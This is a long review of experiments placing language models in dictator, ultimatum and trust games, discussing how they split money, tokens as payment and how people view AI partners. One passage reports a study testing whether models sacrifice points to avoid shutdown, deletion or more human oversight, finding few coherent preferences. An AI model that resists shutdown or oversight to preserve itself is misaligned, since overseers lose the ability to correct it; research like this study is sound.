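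The proposer's results show the test's main weakness. About 34% of people offered $50, the most common offer. A model that always offers $50 ties with those people and beats everyone else. Mei and colleagues concede in a footnote that a model that always makes the most common human choice will always win or tie. They add that an interrogator who also knew how the model plays would identify it every time. Thirty sessions would be enough, because the chance that thirty randomly chosen people would all offer $50 is less than one in a hundred trillion.

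In the dictator role, GPT-4 always gave $50, as did 21% of people, and it lost to the 34% of people who made a more common choice. All of those 34% must have given the same amount, since two amounts each more popular than $50 would together account for over 41% of people. That amount is almost certainly zero, so a completely selfish program that always gave $0 would never lose as dictator and would pass this test with a better score than GPT-4.

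Mei and colleagues point out that all of GPT-4's answers come from a single system, so their narrow range may only resemble the habits of one consistent person. The test can only show whether each choice is ordinary, and a model can make ordinary choices for any of the reasons disputed here.

### The weight on one's own payoff

Mei and colleagues then tried to work out what a player who made these choices might be maximising. They began with a weighted average of the two payoffs:

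**U = b × own payoff + (1 − b) × partner's payoff**

The value of b is 1 for a selfish player, 0 for a player who cares only about the partner, and 0.5 for a player who wants to maximize the two payoffs combined. For each value of b, the researchers calculated the best choice against a random human partner, measured how far each actual choice fell short of it as a share of the best value, and averaged the squared shortfalls. The best-fitting b, which had the smallest average, was 0.5 for both models and 0.6 for people. In the ultimatum game alone, the best-fitting b was 1.0 for all three.

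The study's abstract accordingly describes the models as acting as if they maximised an average of their own and their partner's payoffs. In the dictator game this description has no content. If the dictator gives away g dollars out of 100 and b is 0.5, then

U = 0.5 × (100 − g) + 0.5 × g = 50.

When b = 0.5, U is 50 whether the dictator keeps everything, gives half or gives it all away. Every possible gift therefore fits b = 0.5 perfectly, and Mei and colleagues report zero error at that value for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and people. At b = 0.6, U is 60 − 0.2g, so the best gift is nothing, while at b = 0.4, U is 40 + 0.2g, so the best gift is everything. No value of b makes an equal split the only best choice, yet GPT-4 always split equally. The trustee also divides a fixed total, so every possible return fits b = 0.5 as well.

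The investor's choice is a better test, because the total is not fixed. It is the only choice in the trust game for which b = 0.5 gives a definite prediction. Each dollar the investor sends adds two dollars to the players' combined total, so an investor with a b of 0.5 would send all $100, for a total of $300. GPT-4 never sent more than $50, and the total averaged $192.

In the ultimatum game, GPT-4's error as proposer rounds to zero for every b from 0.6 to 1.0, because $50 was such a profitable offer. The b of 1.0 for that game therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4 became selfish.

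The researchers saw part of this problem. They note that with b at 0.5 the linear formula is indifferent to how the players divide a total, and they add a non-linear version:

**U = (b × √own payoff + (1 − b) × √partner's payoff)²**

The square roots make each extra dollar count for less the more a player already has, so balanced splits score higher. With b at 0.5, keeping all $100 gives a dictator a value of (0.5 × 10)² = 25, while an equal split gives 50, the highest possible. With b at 0.6, the best choice is to keep about $69 and give $31. In general, the best ratio of own payoff to partner's payoff is (b / (1 − b))².

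This version does distinguish between the players. In the dictator game, b is separately estimated at 0.50 for GPT-4, 0.58 for GPT-3.5 and 0.66 for people, using a statistical model in which players choose better options more often but not always. The best gifts at those values are $50, $34 and $21, which are fairly close to the actual averages and in the same order.

However, the preference for balance comes from the square roots, which the researchers assumed rather than estimated. The weights also change between roles. In the same version, GPT-4's b is 0.40 as trustee and 1.0 in the ultimatum game, whereas a player with a steady concern for others should have a similar b in every role. People's b also varies, from 0.48 as trustees to 1.0 in the ultimatum game, so b is more useful as a summary of play in one role than as a measure of motive.

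### Later models and the same human data

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated all of these games except the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with four newer models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two much smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They collected 100 answers per role from each model. As dictator, GPT-4o gave $50 every time, as GPT-4 had. As responder, it named $1 in all 100 answers, whereas GPT-4's answers had a second peak at $50.

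DeepSeek and Qwen, like GPT-4o, gave more than people did as dictators, but only Qwen offered significantly more as proposer. Every model except DeepSeek was willing to accept less than people were. When Wang and colleagues replaced the open question with a list of amounts to choose from, the answers changed significantly in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and role.

GPT-4o passed the Turing test in every role, DeepSeek and Qwen each failed in one, and Llama failed in two. Wang and colleagues read this as a sign that more advanced models behave more like people. But Llama's answers varied almost as much as people's, while GPT-4o nearly always repeated itself. As a share of the possible range, the average standard deviation was 0.23 for people, 0.22 for Llama and 0.05 for GPT-4o. A test that favours common answers would produce these results even if GPT-4o were no closer to people than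 Llama.

The newest results come from *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which compared 20 models with MobLab players. In its main game task, the models had to simulate people, so an unusually large gift would be a poor prediction of what people do rather than a generous choice by the model. The score is the average distance a model's answers would have to move, on a scale of 0 to 100, to match the human distribution.

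All nine commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored exactly 25.8 as dictators, so they almost certainly all gave the same answer every time. The score is compatible with either $0 or $50. Past results from GPT-4 and GPT-4o suggest $50, but a model trying to predict people might well choose the most common human gift.

The same nine models differed widely as investors, scoring from 7.1 (GPT-5.6 Terra) to 57.8 (Gemini 3.1 Flash). Human investors in these data sent about $44 on average, so a model that always sent nothing would score about 44, and only a model that sent nearly everything could score as high as Gemini 3.1 Flash. GPT-4 usually sent half, but clearly not all recent models do.

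Huang and colleagues also asked the models to describe how a whole population would choose, instead of answering as one player at a time. Most general-purpose models became much more accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol's average distance across the games fell from 24.9 to 6.5. It can evidently describe fairly well how much people vary, but its answers as a single player lack that variety. This counts against the idea that the models reproduce the full range of human behavior by default, though they may still be reproducing one stock answer.

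A short persona restores much of the variety. Jackson and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 profiles such as "Altruism: 2 out of 5". Without a profile, its choices clustered on one or two amounts in most roles. With a higher altruism score, it gave more as dictator and returned more as trustee. GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro responded to such profiles in broadly similar ways. The researchers could closely match the human distributions by adjusting the proportions of different profiles. They caution that a good fit does not show that a profile captures anyone's real motives.

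The researchers also looked for individual people whom GPT-4.1 resembled across several roles, which the Turing test does not measure. Among 1,734 people who had played at least five roles, they counted a match when the model's choices differed from the person's by an average of no more than 10% of the possible range. GPT-4.1 matched about three quarters of these people with the best-fitting profile for each, and 30 people without a profile.

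## Dictator games in which the model is paid

The dollars that GPT-4 divided in Mei and colleagues' study existed only in its prompt, so it lost nothing by splitting them evenly. A few months earlier, Johnson and Obradovich (2023) had tried to give language models something to lose. *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism* defines altruism as accepting a personal cost to benefit others, so a test of altruism in this sense requires first finding a cost that the model would bear.

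The experimenters paid the models in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. OpenAI charges its customers by the token. The experiment used four OpenAI models in December 2022: text-ada-001, text-babbage-001, text-curie-001 and text-davinci-003, or Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci for short. Davinci was the most capable. All four are far weaker than the models of late 2026, and OpenAI has since withdrawn them, so outsiders can't rerun the experiment.

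### A task with no recipient

A model that gives away 30 of its 100 tokens may be sharing, but it may also place no value on tokens, or it may have produced a number without following the rules. Johnson and Obradovich therefore began with a task that involved nobody else, in which the model picked its own payoff from a range. If the model takes the most it can when alone and gives some away when there is a recipient, confusion and indifference become less likely explanations for the gift.

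The task had two versions, labelled Accept and Refuse. Judging by the labels, the model named the amount it would take in the first and the amount it would turn down in the second. If so, the best answer was the largest available number in Accept and zero in Refuse, so a model could not do well in both just by favouring large numbers.

Only Davinci took the largest payoff more often than not. It did so in 92% of trials. The regressions that Johnson and Obradovich report in their supplement also make it possible to estimate how often each model took the maximum in each version when the stakes were very small:

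| Model | Usable answers | Took the maximum (Accept) | Took the maximum (Refuse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 731 | Under 1% | 31% |
| Babbage | 1,959 | 40% | Under 1% |
| Curie | 1,767 | 2% | 34% |
| Davinci | 1,980 | 74% | 96% |

Babbage looks moderately self-interested in the Accept version and extremely self-denying in the Refuse version, most likely because it often named a large number whatever the question was. Ada and Curie show the opposite pattern, which is consistent with a tendency to name small numbers. Davinci did well in both versions and took the maximum more often as the stakes rose.

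The weaker models also produced a lot of nonsense. Johnson and Obradovich read the answers and wrote text filters to remove long strings of numbers, repetitions of the prompt and muddled replies. After filtering, Ada had only 37% as many usable answers as Davinci, and the remaining answers may not be typical of how it responds.

### What the models gave

In the dictator games, each model divided an endowment with another AI, the human experimenter or an anonymous charity. The supplement's regressions combine the experimenter and the charity into one group and compare it with AI recipients. One can recover the average shares from the coefficients with the formula

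average share = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

For Davinci, x is −0.70 when the recipient is an AI, which gives a share of 33%. For the other recipients x is lower by 0.51, or −1.21, which gives 23%. The same calculation for all four models gives:

| Model | Usable decisions | Share given to another AI | Share given to the experimenter or charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1,840 | 2% | 1% |
| Babbage | 4,457 | 21% | 20% |
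| Curie | 4,702 | 18% | 19% |
| Davinci | 4,946 | 33% | 23% |

The standard errors imply that about four in five decisions had an AI recipient, so Davinci made roughly 4,000 choices with an AI as the recipient and 1,000 with the experimenter or the charity. Even a sample this large shows only how Davinci answered these particular prompts.

Davinci's shares lie on either side of the human average of 28% and well below the even split that GPT-4 later chose without pay. Babbage gave 21% on average, which is also fairly close to the human figure. But in the solo task it couldn't reliably pick the larger payoff for itself, so we can't infer from its gifts how it weighs its own payoff against anyone else's. The average also describes few of Babbage's choices, because Ada, Babbage and Curie mostly gave either almost nothing or almost everything.

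Davinci is the only model whose gifts differed significantly by recipient. It gave more to another AI than to the experimenter or a charity, which concern for the recipient's welfare doesn't easily explain. The experimenter could have used extra tokens to buy more of OpenAI's services, and a charity might have found some use for them, but another AI had no evident way to benefit. Perhaps Davinci treated tokens as something that only an AI would need. Its giving doesn't look much like a copy of human behavior, since people usually give more to a charity than to an anonymous stranger.

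Davinci may also have given tokens away because the dictator game's wording suggested that it should. The solo task can't rule this out, because it removes both the recipient and the talk of sharing, and List's experiments showed that the options on offer can strongly affect what people think they ought to do. A closer control would keep the dictator game's wording but have the tokens go to waste instead of to a recipient. If Davinci had still given up a third of them, its gifts in the original game would have had little to do with benefiting anyone.

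### Whether tokens are a cost

Economists pay participants so that their choices have consequences they care about. Vernon Smith, who developed the theory behind this practice, required among other things that participants want more of the payment, that the amount depend on their choices, and that it outweigh their other reasons for choosing. Tokens do not easily meet any of these conditions. Johnson and Obradovich call the incentives real but report no payout. Even with a payout, Davinci would have had no account to keep the tokens in and no way to spend them. It also kept no memory between prompts, so it could not later have missed the tokens it gave away.

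Davinci took as many tokens as it could when it was alone, but this doesn't show that it wanted them, because models also maximise payoffs that are obviously worthless. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling et al., 2024), nine models played a simple game for points. Instructions naming points as the goal were enough to make every model choose the highest-scoring option in all 50 runs of the basic version.

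A more recent experiment suggests that some models treat such tasks as arithmetic. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered nine models a choice between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or none. They varied the sure amount to find the point at which each model stopped gambling. GPT-5.6 Sol stopped at the same amount whether it was playing for itself, a human or another AI. It evidently compared the sure amount with the gamble's expected value of 10 tokens and took the larger. A model that works like this could pass Johnson and Obradovich's solo task without wanting anything.

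The other eight models did respond when the researchers attached a consequence to the tokens. In some prompts, the final number of tokens determined how many extra processor cores the recipient AI would get, and in others, how strongly the AI's later answers would be steered toward helpful behavior. For a human recipient, each token was worth $10. Of the 20 shifts distinguishable from noise, 18 were toward the sure amount. Claude Opus 5 became more cautious with every consequence for an AI, while Gemini 3.8 Flash reacted only to money for a human.

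A stated consequence can change what a recent model chooses, but nobody gives anything away in these gambles. The shifts also don't show that the models took the stakes to be real, which Mikaelson and colleagues leave open. People tend to become more cautious when real money is at stake, and a model could have learned that pattern from text about people.

Offers of pay seem to do even less when the task requires work. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave eight tasks that economists use to measure effort to 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Promising money for each correct answer had no detectable effect on accuracy. The models already did almost perfectly on some tasks, such as adding three numbers, which left little room for improvement. But they averaged only 25% on small sudokus and 27% on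 counting zeros in a grid. They may have lacked something other than effort on these tasks, and the researchers also capped the length of each answer, which limited how much extra work a model could put in.

If tokens and promised dollars are poor stakes for a model, consequences closer to its own situation might work better. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) adapted Keeling and colleagues' game for eight models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families. A model could choose 1, 2 or 3 and earned that many points. In five versions, choosing 3 also brought a penalty: less computing capacity, restricted capabilities, more human oversight, shutdown or deletion. In a sixth, choosing 2 brought free time. The severity of the penalty, or the amount of free time, ranged from 0 to 10, and the researchers collected 50 answers at each level.

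The test assumes that a model with a preference against deletion would give up points to avoid it, and would do so more readily as the threat grows. This rarely happened. Of the 48 combinations of model and consequence, 26 showed no detectable trade-off and, according to the paper's abstract, only 5 showed a coherent preference. (The introduction gives 8.3%, which would be 4.) The prompts also told the models to maximise points, so a model that ignored the threat may have been following instructions. Still, the results give little reason to think that these models had stable preferences about even the most drastic things that could happen to them.

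Something can count as a loss to a model, in the sense that matters for these games, if the model reliably gives up other goals to avoid it, gives up more when more of it is at stake, and does so under different wordings. Losing money meets these conditions for most people. This is probably the right kind of test, because it doesn't require deciding whether a model can feel a loss.

Tokens might work as payment in a different experiment. An experimenter could give two copies of a model a hard problem each and a fixed budget of tokens for solving it, and let one copy transfer part of its budget to the other. The experimenter would enforce the budgets, so a copy that gave tokens away would have fewer left for its own problem and be more likely to fail. Assistant training rewards models for completing tasks, so failure is more plausibly a loss to a model than a smaller number in a prompt is.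 The experiment would still need a solo task to check that a copy keeps its tokens when nobody else needs them.

### Real money for the recipient

Making the recipient's gain real is much easier. An experimenter can let the model decide how much of an actual $10 goes to a charity and then make the donation. The model would give up nothing, but a real person or organisation would gain or lose by its choice.

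An experiment in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) comes fairly close to a dictator game in which the model is paid, since it combines real payments with choices a model makes for someone else. Human participants first made decisions for real stakes, including decisions about sharing with others. They then predicted what GPT-4o would choose in the same situations on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus if they came close to its average answer. GPT-4o's choices affected what participants earned by determining which predictions won the bonus, not by giving them a share of any money.

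In every situation, the participants' average prediction of GPT-4o's choice was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals also tended to predict that the model would do what they had done. People seem quick to assume that a model chooses as they would, which is a reason to be cautious about inferring motives from a model's gifts.

### From altruism to completions

Johnson and Obradovich published their work in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025 as *Testing for completions that simulate altruism in early language models*. The preprint's full title had referred to evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism "in an artificially intelligent agent". The published title omits self-interest and replaces "agent" with "early language models" and "behavior" with "completions", the technical term for the text that a model produces in response to a prompt.

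By the preprint's definition, Davinci could be altruistic only if it lost something of value by giving up tokens. The new wording avoids this problem, because a completion can simulate altruism even if the tokens are worthless, just as a novelist can write a generous character without giving anything away. "Simulate" could be read as ruling out a prosocial motive, which the dictator games can't do either, but it describes the evidence better than "altruism" did.

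Lifeboat Foundation's *Social experiments assess ‘artificial’ altruism displayed by large language models*, a repost of a Tech Xplore report, quotes Johnson on how he came to the subject after years of building computer simulations in which members of a population can accept a loss to benefit one another. Researchers who build such simulations use "altruism" for this pattern of loss and benefit, without supposing that a simulated creature cares about its neighbours. The preprint's original wording may therefore have claimed less about motive than most readers would assume.

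## Ultimatum games with different stakes and partners

In the ultimatum game, even a selfish proposer has a reason to offer a good share, because the responder may reject a low offer. Fear of rejection gives no reason to offer more than half, though, since nearly everyone accepts an even split. Yet some language models offer 60%, 80% or even all of the money. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, a University of Chicago working paper, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) varied the stake and the partner to find out when models do this.

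### Six models, four stakes and two kinds of partner

The experiment used GPT-5 mini and five open-weight models: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral 7B. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. All six are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

In the proposer prompts, the model either divided a fictitious sum between itself and a partner or advised a person who had to divide it. The sum was $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000, and the partner was either a person or another AI. Each model answered each of the 16 resulting prompts 50 or 100 times, starting afresh every time. The researchers assigned no personas and discarded answers in which the two shares did not add up to the total. In a second set of 16 prompts, the model named the smallest share that it would accept as responder,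 or that the person it was advising should accept.

The table gives average offers and acceptance thresholds as percentages of the total. The three middle columns each show how many percentage points the offer changed when one feature of the prompt changed and the other two stayed the same.

| Model | Average offer | Stake ten times larger | Human responder, not AI | Advising a person, not playing for itself | Average acceptance threshold |
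|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 32B | 33% | −5 | +27 | −13 | 16% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | +6 | −24 | No clear change | 12% |
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | No clear change | +7 | −10 | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | −16 | +13 | −5 | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | −6 | No clear change | −72 | 10% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | −6 | +7 | No clear change | 47% |

Most models gave nearly the same answer each time they received the same prompt. For four of them, the stake and the players therefore account for 84% to 94% of the variation in offers. The share is 29% for GPT-5 mini and 14% for Mistral, whose answers to the same prompt varied more.

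Offers varied predictably, but the effect of the stake depended on the partner and on whom the model was playing for. When DeepSeek played for itself against another AI, the paper's regression estimates that it offered 54% of $10 but only 6% of $10,000. Against a person, it offered half at every stake. When Gemma played for itself against another AI, its offer fell from 50% to 5% as the stake grew. But when it advised a person who was facing an AI, its recommended offer rose with the stake from almost nothing to about 86%.

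A larger sum gives neither a selfish player nor one who dislikes inequality much reason to offer a different percentage, and people lower the percentage only slightly. Llama 3.2 3B lowers it by about 47 percentage points when the sum rises from $10 to $10,000. The model has no real money at stake, so it may have learned from human writing that people are more careful with large sums, and then exaggerated the effect.

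Araujo and Uhlig sort the offers into three "modes". In "Spock mode", named after the logical character in *Star Trek*, the model plays roughly as a selfish player would. GPT-5 mini came closest, often reasoning that a rational responder accepts any positive amount, so the proposer should offer 1%. In "Human mode", the model offers close to an even split, as the DeepSeek model did with human responders. In "Altruistic mode", it offers considerably more than half.

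The modes describe answers to particular prompts better than they describe models. Llama 3.3 70B's offers averaged 44%, which looks similar to what people offer, but with $10 at stake, it offered about 92% when playing for itself and recommended about 20% when advising a person.

### Why more than half is hard to explain

On average, Mistral offered 62% of the stake and Llama 3.2 3B offered 68%. None of the societies that Henrich and colleagues studied averaged more than 58%, and under the inequality-aversion formula, a proposer has no reason to offer more than half.

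A selfish proposer loses money by offering more than the responder's minimum. Suppose there is $100 to divide and the responder would accept no less than $40. A proposer who offers $60 keeps $40 instead of $60, so she loses $20, or a third of the most she could have earned.

A proposer may not know what the responder will accept, but this rarely justifies offering more than half. GPT-4 earned $46 on average by offering half of $100 to the human responders in Mei and colleagues' study. An offer of $60 would have earned it at most $40.

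In their written explanations, the models nevertheless tend to justify generous offers as a way to avoid rejection. In one answer, Mistral advised a person facing an AI to keep $1 of the $10 and offer $9, to make a payoff above zero more likely. This would earn the person more on average than an even split only if the responder refused even splits more than four times out of five. When Mistral was the responder, the smallest share it would accept averaged 47%.

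Some explanations also contain errors in game theory, such as calling the game zero-sum, although a rejection leaves both players worse off, or recommending tit-for-tat (copying the partner's last move) in a game with only one round. Araujo and Uhlig also count it as a mistake to call a very generous split a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by changing only their own strategy. The claim is technically correct, since if the responder refuses anything below $90, the proposer's best offer is $90. Backward induction rules this equilibrium out, because a selfish responder who was offered $80 would take it.

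In the abstract of the National Bureau of Economic Research version of the paper, Araujo and Uhlig state that the altruistic offers "actually reflect acceptance risk", which goes further than this evidence allows. In the Chicago version, they warn that a model's explanation does not reliably show how the model arrived at its offer. The models had to give the explanation before the amounts, so mentioning rejection may have raised their offers. But a proposer who was weighing the risk of rejection against the money would seldom offer more than half.

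### Whether assistant training is responsible

Araujo and Uhlig think the likely cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. They suggest this training may make models too polite to bargain well, but they did not test the same models without it, so the explanation is a guess.

Llama 3.3 70B behaved most like an assistant that habitually serves its user and has no use for money of its own. When it played for itself, it gave nearly everything to its partner, but when it advised a person, it mostly protected that person's money. The wording of the prompts could also explain the difference, because only the advice prompts called the decision "an economic problem", which may have led the model to give a textbook answer.

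The two models with the highest average offers fit less well. Mistral recommended giving away well over half of a user's money, and so did Llama 3.2 3B at small stakes, which does little to help the user. As responders, Mistral required close to half to accept an offer, and Llama 3.2 3B required at least half unless it was playing for itself against another AI. An agreeable assistant should accept low offers as well as make high ones. These were the two smallest models in the experiment, so they may simply have played badly.

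In *Is AI Becoming More Human?*, Gu repeated the experiment later in 2026 with five newer and larger models (ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro), using the same four stakes and the same pairings of people and AIs. All five offered between 30% and 47%, and the extreme modes did not appear. Since all five have gone through assistant training, this suggests that such training does not generally push offers above half.

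*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models in 38 games. In the ultimatum game, the Anthropic models, including Claude Opus 4.6, offered 40% to 50% of the total, while OpenAI's newest models offered less. The strongest models completed only one trial per condition, against simple programmed opponents, so their individual averages are rough. But the results again suggest that behavior differs by developer and that assistant training does not affect every model in the same way.

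### How much the proposers lose

Araujo and Uhlig's third finding is that proposers forgo a large share of the money they could have earned, and generally more when the responder is human. They measure the loss as

**forgone share = (highest possible payoff − actual payoff) / highest possible payoff**

If a proposer offers $60 when $40 would have been enough, the loss is (60 − 40) / 60, or 33%. If the offer is too low, the responder rejects it and the loss is 100%. The calculation assumes that every human responder accepts 25% or more. For AI responders, it uses the average threshold that the same model named as responder.

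In seven of the paper's ten comparisons between human and AI responders, the loss was clearly larger with a human. Llama 3.2 3B, playing for itself, lost 47% against an AI and 77% against a person. Its loss against people came from offering them more than 80% of the money.

But some of the other losses come from offering too little. When Gemma advised a person facing another person, it lost 100%, because it recommended offers so low that the responder would have rejected them all. GPT-5 mini, playing for itself, lost 8% against an AI and 60% against a person. An AI with GPT-5 mini's own threshold would have accepted almost any offer. GPT-5 mini offered people more than it offered AIs, about 18% of the total on average, but many of these offers were still below the assumed 25% threshold.

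Araujo and Uhlig read the losses as further evidence that alignment training has made the models too generous. The losses alone can't support that, because the measure counts both generous and greedy offers. The offers are better evidence of whether models treat human partners more kindly, and the results are mixed. Four of the six models offered people more, Gemma offered them much less, and Llama 3.3 70B showed no clear difference.

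### Simulated responders with names

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023) also used the ultimatum game to test whether a model could predict what many different people would do. The researchers wrote short scenarios about named players. In one, Mr. Wagner has $10 and offers Ms. Huang $4, and the text stops just before she decides. The researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to "accept" and "reject" for every whole-dollar offer from $0 to $10 and for 10,000 pairs of names, with surnames from five racial groups.

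The smaller OpenAI models were insensitive to the size of the offer. The smallest, text-ada-001, was about as likely to accept an unfair offer as a fair one. An acceptance from such a model is therefore not evidence of its attitude to low offers. The most capable model tested, text-davinci-002, came close to human acceptance rates. Its simulated responders almost always accepted offers of half or more and rarely accepted $1 or less.

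Acceptance rates also varied with the gender implied by the players' names. Simulated men accepted $2 from a woman about 60% of the time, while simulated women accepted $2 from a man about 20% of the time. Studies of people have often found gender differences in this game, but their direction varies. The difference in the model's responses may reflect a stereotype about chivalrous men.

Aher and colleagues recognised that the models' training text almost certainly described the experiments they were simulating. They wrote new material that the models could not have seen for their three other experiments, but not for the ultimatum game. Text-davinci-002 may therefore have matched the human acceptance rates by reproducing published results.

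### Generosity or fear of rejection

Separating generosity from fear of rejection requires comparing a player's ultimatum offers with its gifts in the dictator game. People offer more as proposers than they give as dictators.

Schmidt, Bonati and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-3.5 altruistic advice is sensitive to reciprocal concerns*, asked text-davinci-003 to advise people who had 10 euros to divide. On average, it recommended giving 6.44 euros in the dictator game but offering only 4.13 in the ultimatum game. People do the reverse, giving more when the other player can refuse. The model's average recommendation was lower in the ultimatum game at all three temperatures the researchers tried.

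The model also got a rule of the ultimatum game wrong. When the researchers asked how much a proposer has left after the responder rejects an offer of 2 euros, it always answered 10 euros, but the correct answer is nothing. If proposers did keep the 10 euros after a rejection, they would risk no more than dictators do, so this mistake doesn't explain why the two recommendations differed.

Schmidt and colleagues suggest that the model may have treated the dictator game as an occasion for kindness and the ultimatum game as a competition. The model could also have been reproducing published results in the ultimatum game, since its figure is close to the published human average. That would not explain its dictator figure, which is more than twice the human average. A habit from assistant training may explain the dictator figure better.

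The researchers also tested whether the model would reward kindness. In some prompts, the recipient had earlier given the dictator between 1 and 10 euros. The recommended amount rose by about 45 cents for each euro of that gift. But the model recommended giving less to a recipient who had made a small gift than to one in the standard game, who had given nothing. A player who consistently rewarded kindness would not do this. Mentioning the gift probably made the model treat the decision as an exchange, in which a small gift calls for a small return.

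When advising responders, the model rarely recommended rejecting even very unfair offers. At a temperature of 0.5, it almost never did. At 1.5, it recommended rejecting roughly 10% of the most unfair offers, still far below the human rate. The increase may reflect punishment of unfair proposers, since the model almost never rejected the same unequal split when no proposer had chosen it. But a higher temperature also makes any unlikely answer more common.

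One result went the other way, when the researchers let the person asking for advice choose between keeping all 10 euros, with nothing for the other player, and leaving both with nothing. In more than 35% of answers, the model recommended leaving both with nothing. In the inequality-aversion formula, this requires a β (dislike of being ahead) above 1, which Fehr and Schmidt ruled out. Concern for the other player's welfare can't explain it either, because that player gets nothing in both cases.

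These results come from an old model that got basic questions about the game wrong, but some recent models also fail to offer more when the other player can refuse. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, tested ten leading models, and only five offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game. Four of the ten were consistently more generous than people. A model that offers the same share in both games may be generous in both, or it may be giving a stock answer to similar questions.

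### How people treat AI partners

People are somewhat less generous when an AI decides for the other side. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had 2,905 people play for real money. Sometimes a January 2023 version of ChatGPT made the other participant's decision, but that participant still received the payoff. Proposers offered 4.81 out of 10 units when a person would respond and 4.53 when ChatGPT would. Responders demanded slightly more from ChatGPT than from a person, 4.17 units compared with 4.12. In a trust game, 62% sent money when ChatGPT would decide how much to return, compared with 74% when a person would. Participants who didn't know whether they were facing a person or ChatGPT behaved as if they were playing with a person. When participants could let ChatGPT make their own decisions, they did so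 38% of the time if the other player would know and 41% if the other player would not.

Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 1,153 people in Britain to rate every way of dividing £10 in a dictator game, and paid them for matching the most common rating. Participants rated the even split as the most appropriate, whether a person made the decision or a model made it for someone. But they rated eight of the eleven splits as less appropriate when they came from a model, and the gap was larger for selfish splits than for generous ones. Nearly twice as many people gave their highest rating to handing over the whole £10 when a model was the dictator, although they were still a minority. In a second experiment, on the ultimatum game, 1,505 Americans thought it more acceptable to reject a model's offer than a person's, mainly when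 the offer was above half. They did not object more to a model rejecting an offer on someone's behalf than to the person rejecting it.

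## Trust games, once and repeated

An investor who sends $5 of her $10 to a trustee may expect him to return more than $5. She may also just want him to have the $15 it becomes, or she may not mind the risk. Economists often treat the amount sent as a measure of trust, but it can depend on all three. This problem is worse for language models, because many of them give money away even when the recipient can't return any.

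### Subtracting generosity

Cox (2004), in *How to identify trust and reciprocity*, proposed measuring generosity separately from trust. Suppose a player sends $6 in the trust game. She then plays a dictator game with a multiplier, in which the experimenter still triples the transfer but the trustee can't return anything. If she sends $4 there, generosity accounts for $4 of the original $6 and trust for the other $2, which she would regret sending if the trustee kept everything.

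Cox compared different groups of students. The 32 investors in his trust game sent $5.97 on average, and the 30 players who could get nothing back sent $3.63. The difference of $2.34, or 39% of the investors' average transfer, is his estimate of trust. In the no-return version, 19 of the 30 players sent something. Dislike of inequality alone doesn't explain this, because both players started with $10 and each dollar sent put the sender $4 further behind.

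Cox did the same for trustees. In a third version, 32 people received the same amounts as the trustees, but the other player had not chosen to send the money. They gave the other player $2.06 on average, while the real trustees returned $4.94. Cox attributes the extra $2.88 to reciprocity, the wish to repay a kindness.

Only the result for investors has held up. Mayo, McCabe and Krueger (2020), in *Studying the Robustness of the Triadic Trust Design with Mechanical Turk Subjects*, repeated the experiment with online workers and found trust but no reciprocity. Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, found the same with Americans recruited online. In a single round, then, an investor's choice to trust may not lead even people to return more.

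The subtraction also can't separate an expectation of profit from a liking for risk. Cox's investors lost about a dollar on average, and Ashraf and colleagues (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, note that investors have typically lost money since the first trust experiment. But risk tolerance doesn't seem to explain much. Keupp, Grüneisen and colleagues (2026), in *The role of future planning, patience, and risk tolerance for prospective reciprocity*, had 297 people in Britain play both the trust game and the no-return version. Seven measures of planning, patience and willingness to gamble explained only about 3% of the variation in the difference between the two transfers, adjusted for the number of measures.

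Most of these people sent the same amount in both games, which reveals another weakness of the subtraction. Ashraf and colleagues point out that it assumes the motives add up. Someone might send $5 out of kindness when nothing can come back and $5 as an investment when something can, and the subtraction would then show no trust.

### GPT-4 in the role of 53 people

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, applied Cox's comparison to nine models: GPT-4, three other OpenAI models, two sizes of Llama 2 and three sizes of Vicuna. All of them are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. They had GPT-4 write 53 personas, each with a name, age, job and background, and then prompted each model to forget that it was an AI and answer as a given persona. Before choosing an amount, the model had to write the persona's beliefs, desires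 and intentions.

The human figures in this table come from Cox's experiment and from an earlier study of gambles.

| Choice | People | GPT-4 with personas |
|---|---|---|
| Sent when the partner can return money | $5.97 | $6.90 |
| Sent when the partner cannot | $3.63 | $6.30 |
| Relied on a partner with a 46% chance of repaying | 54% | 72% |
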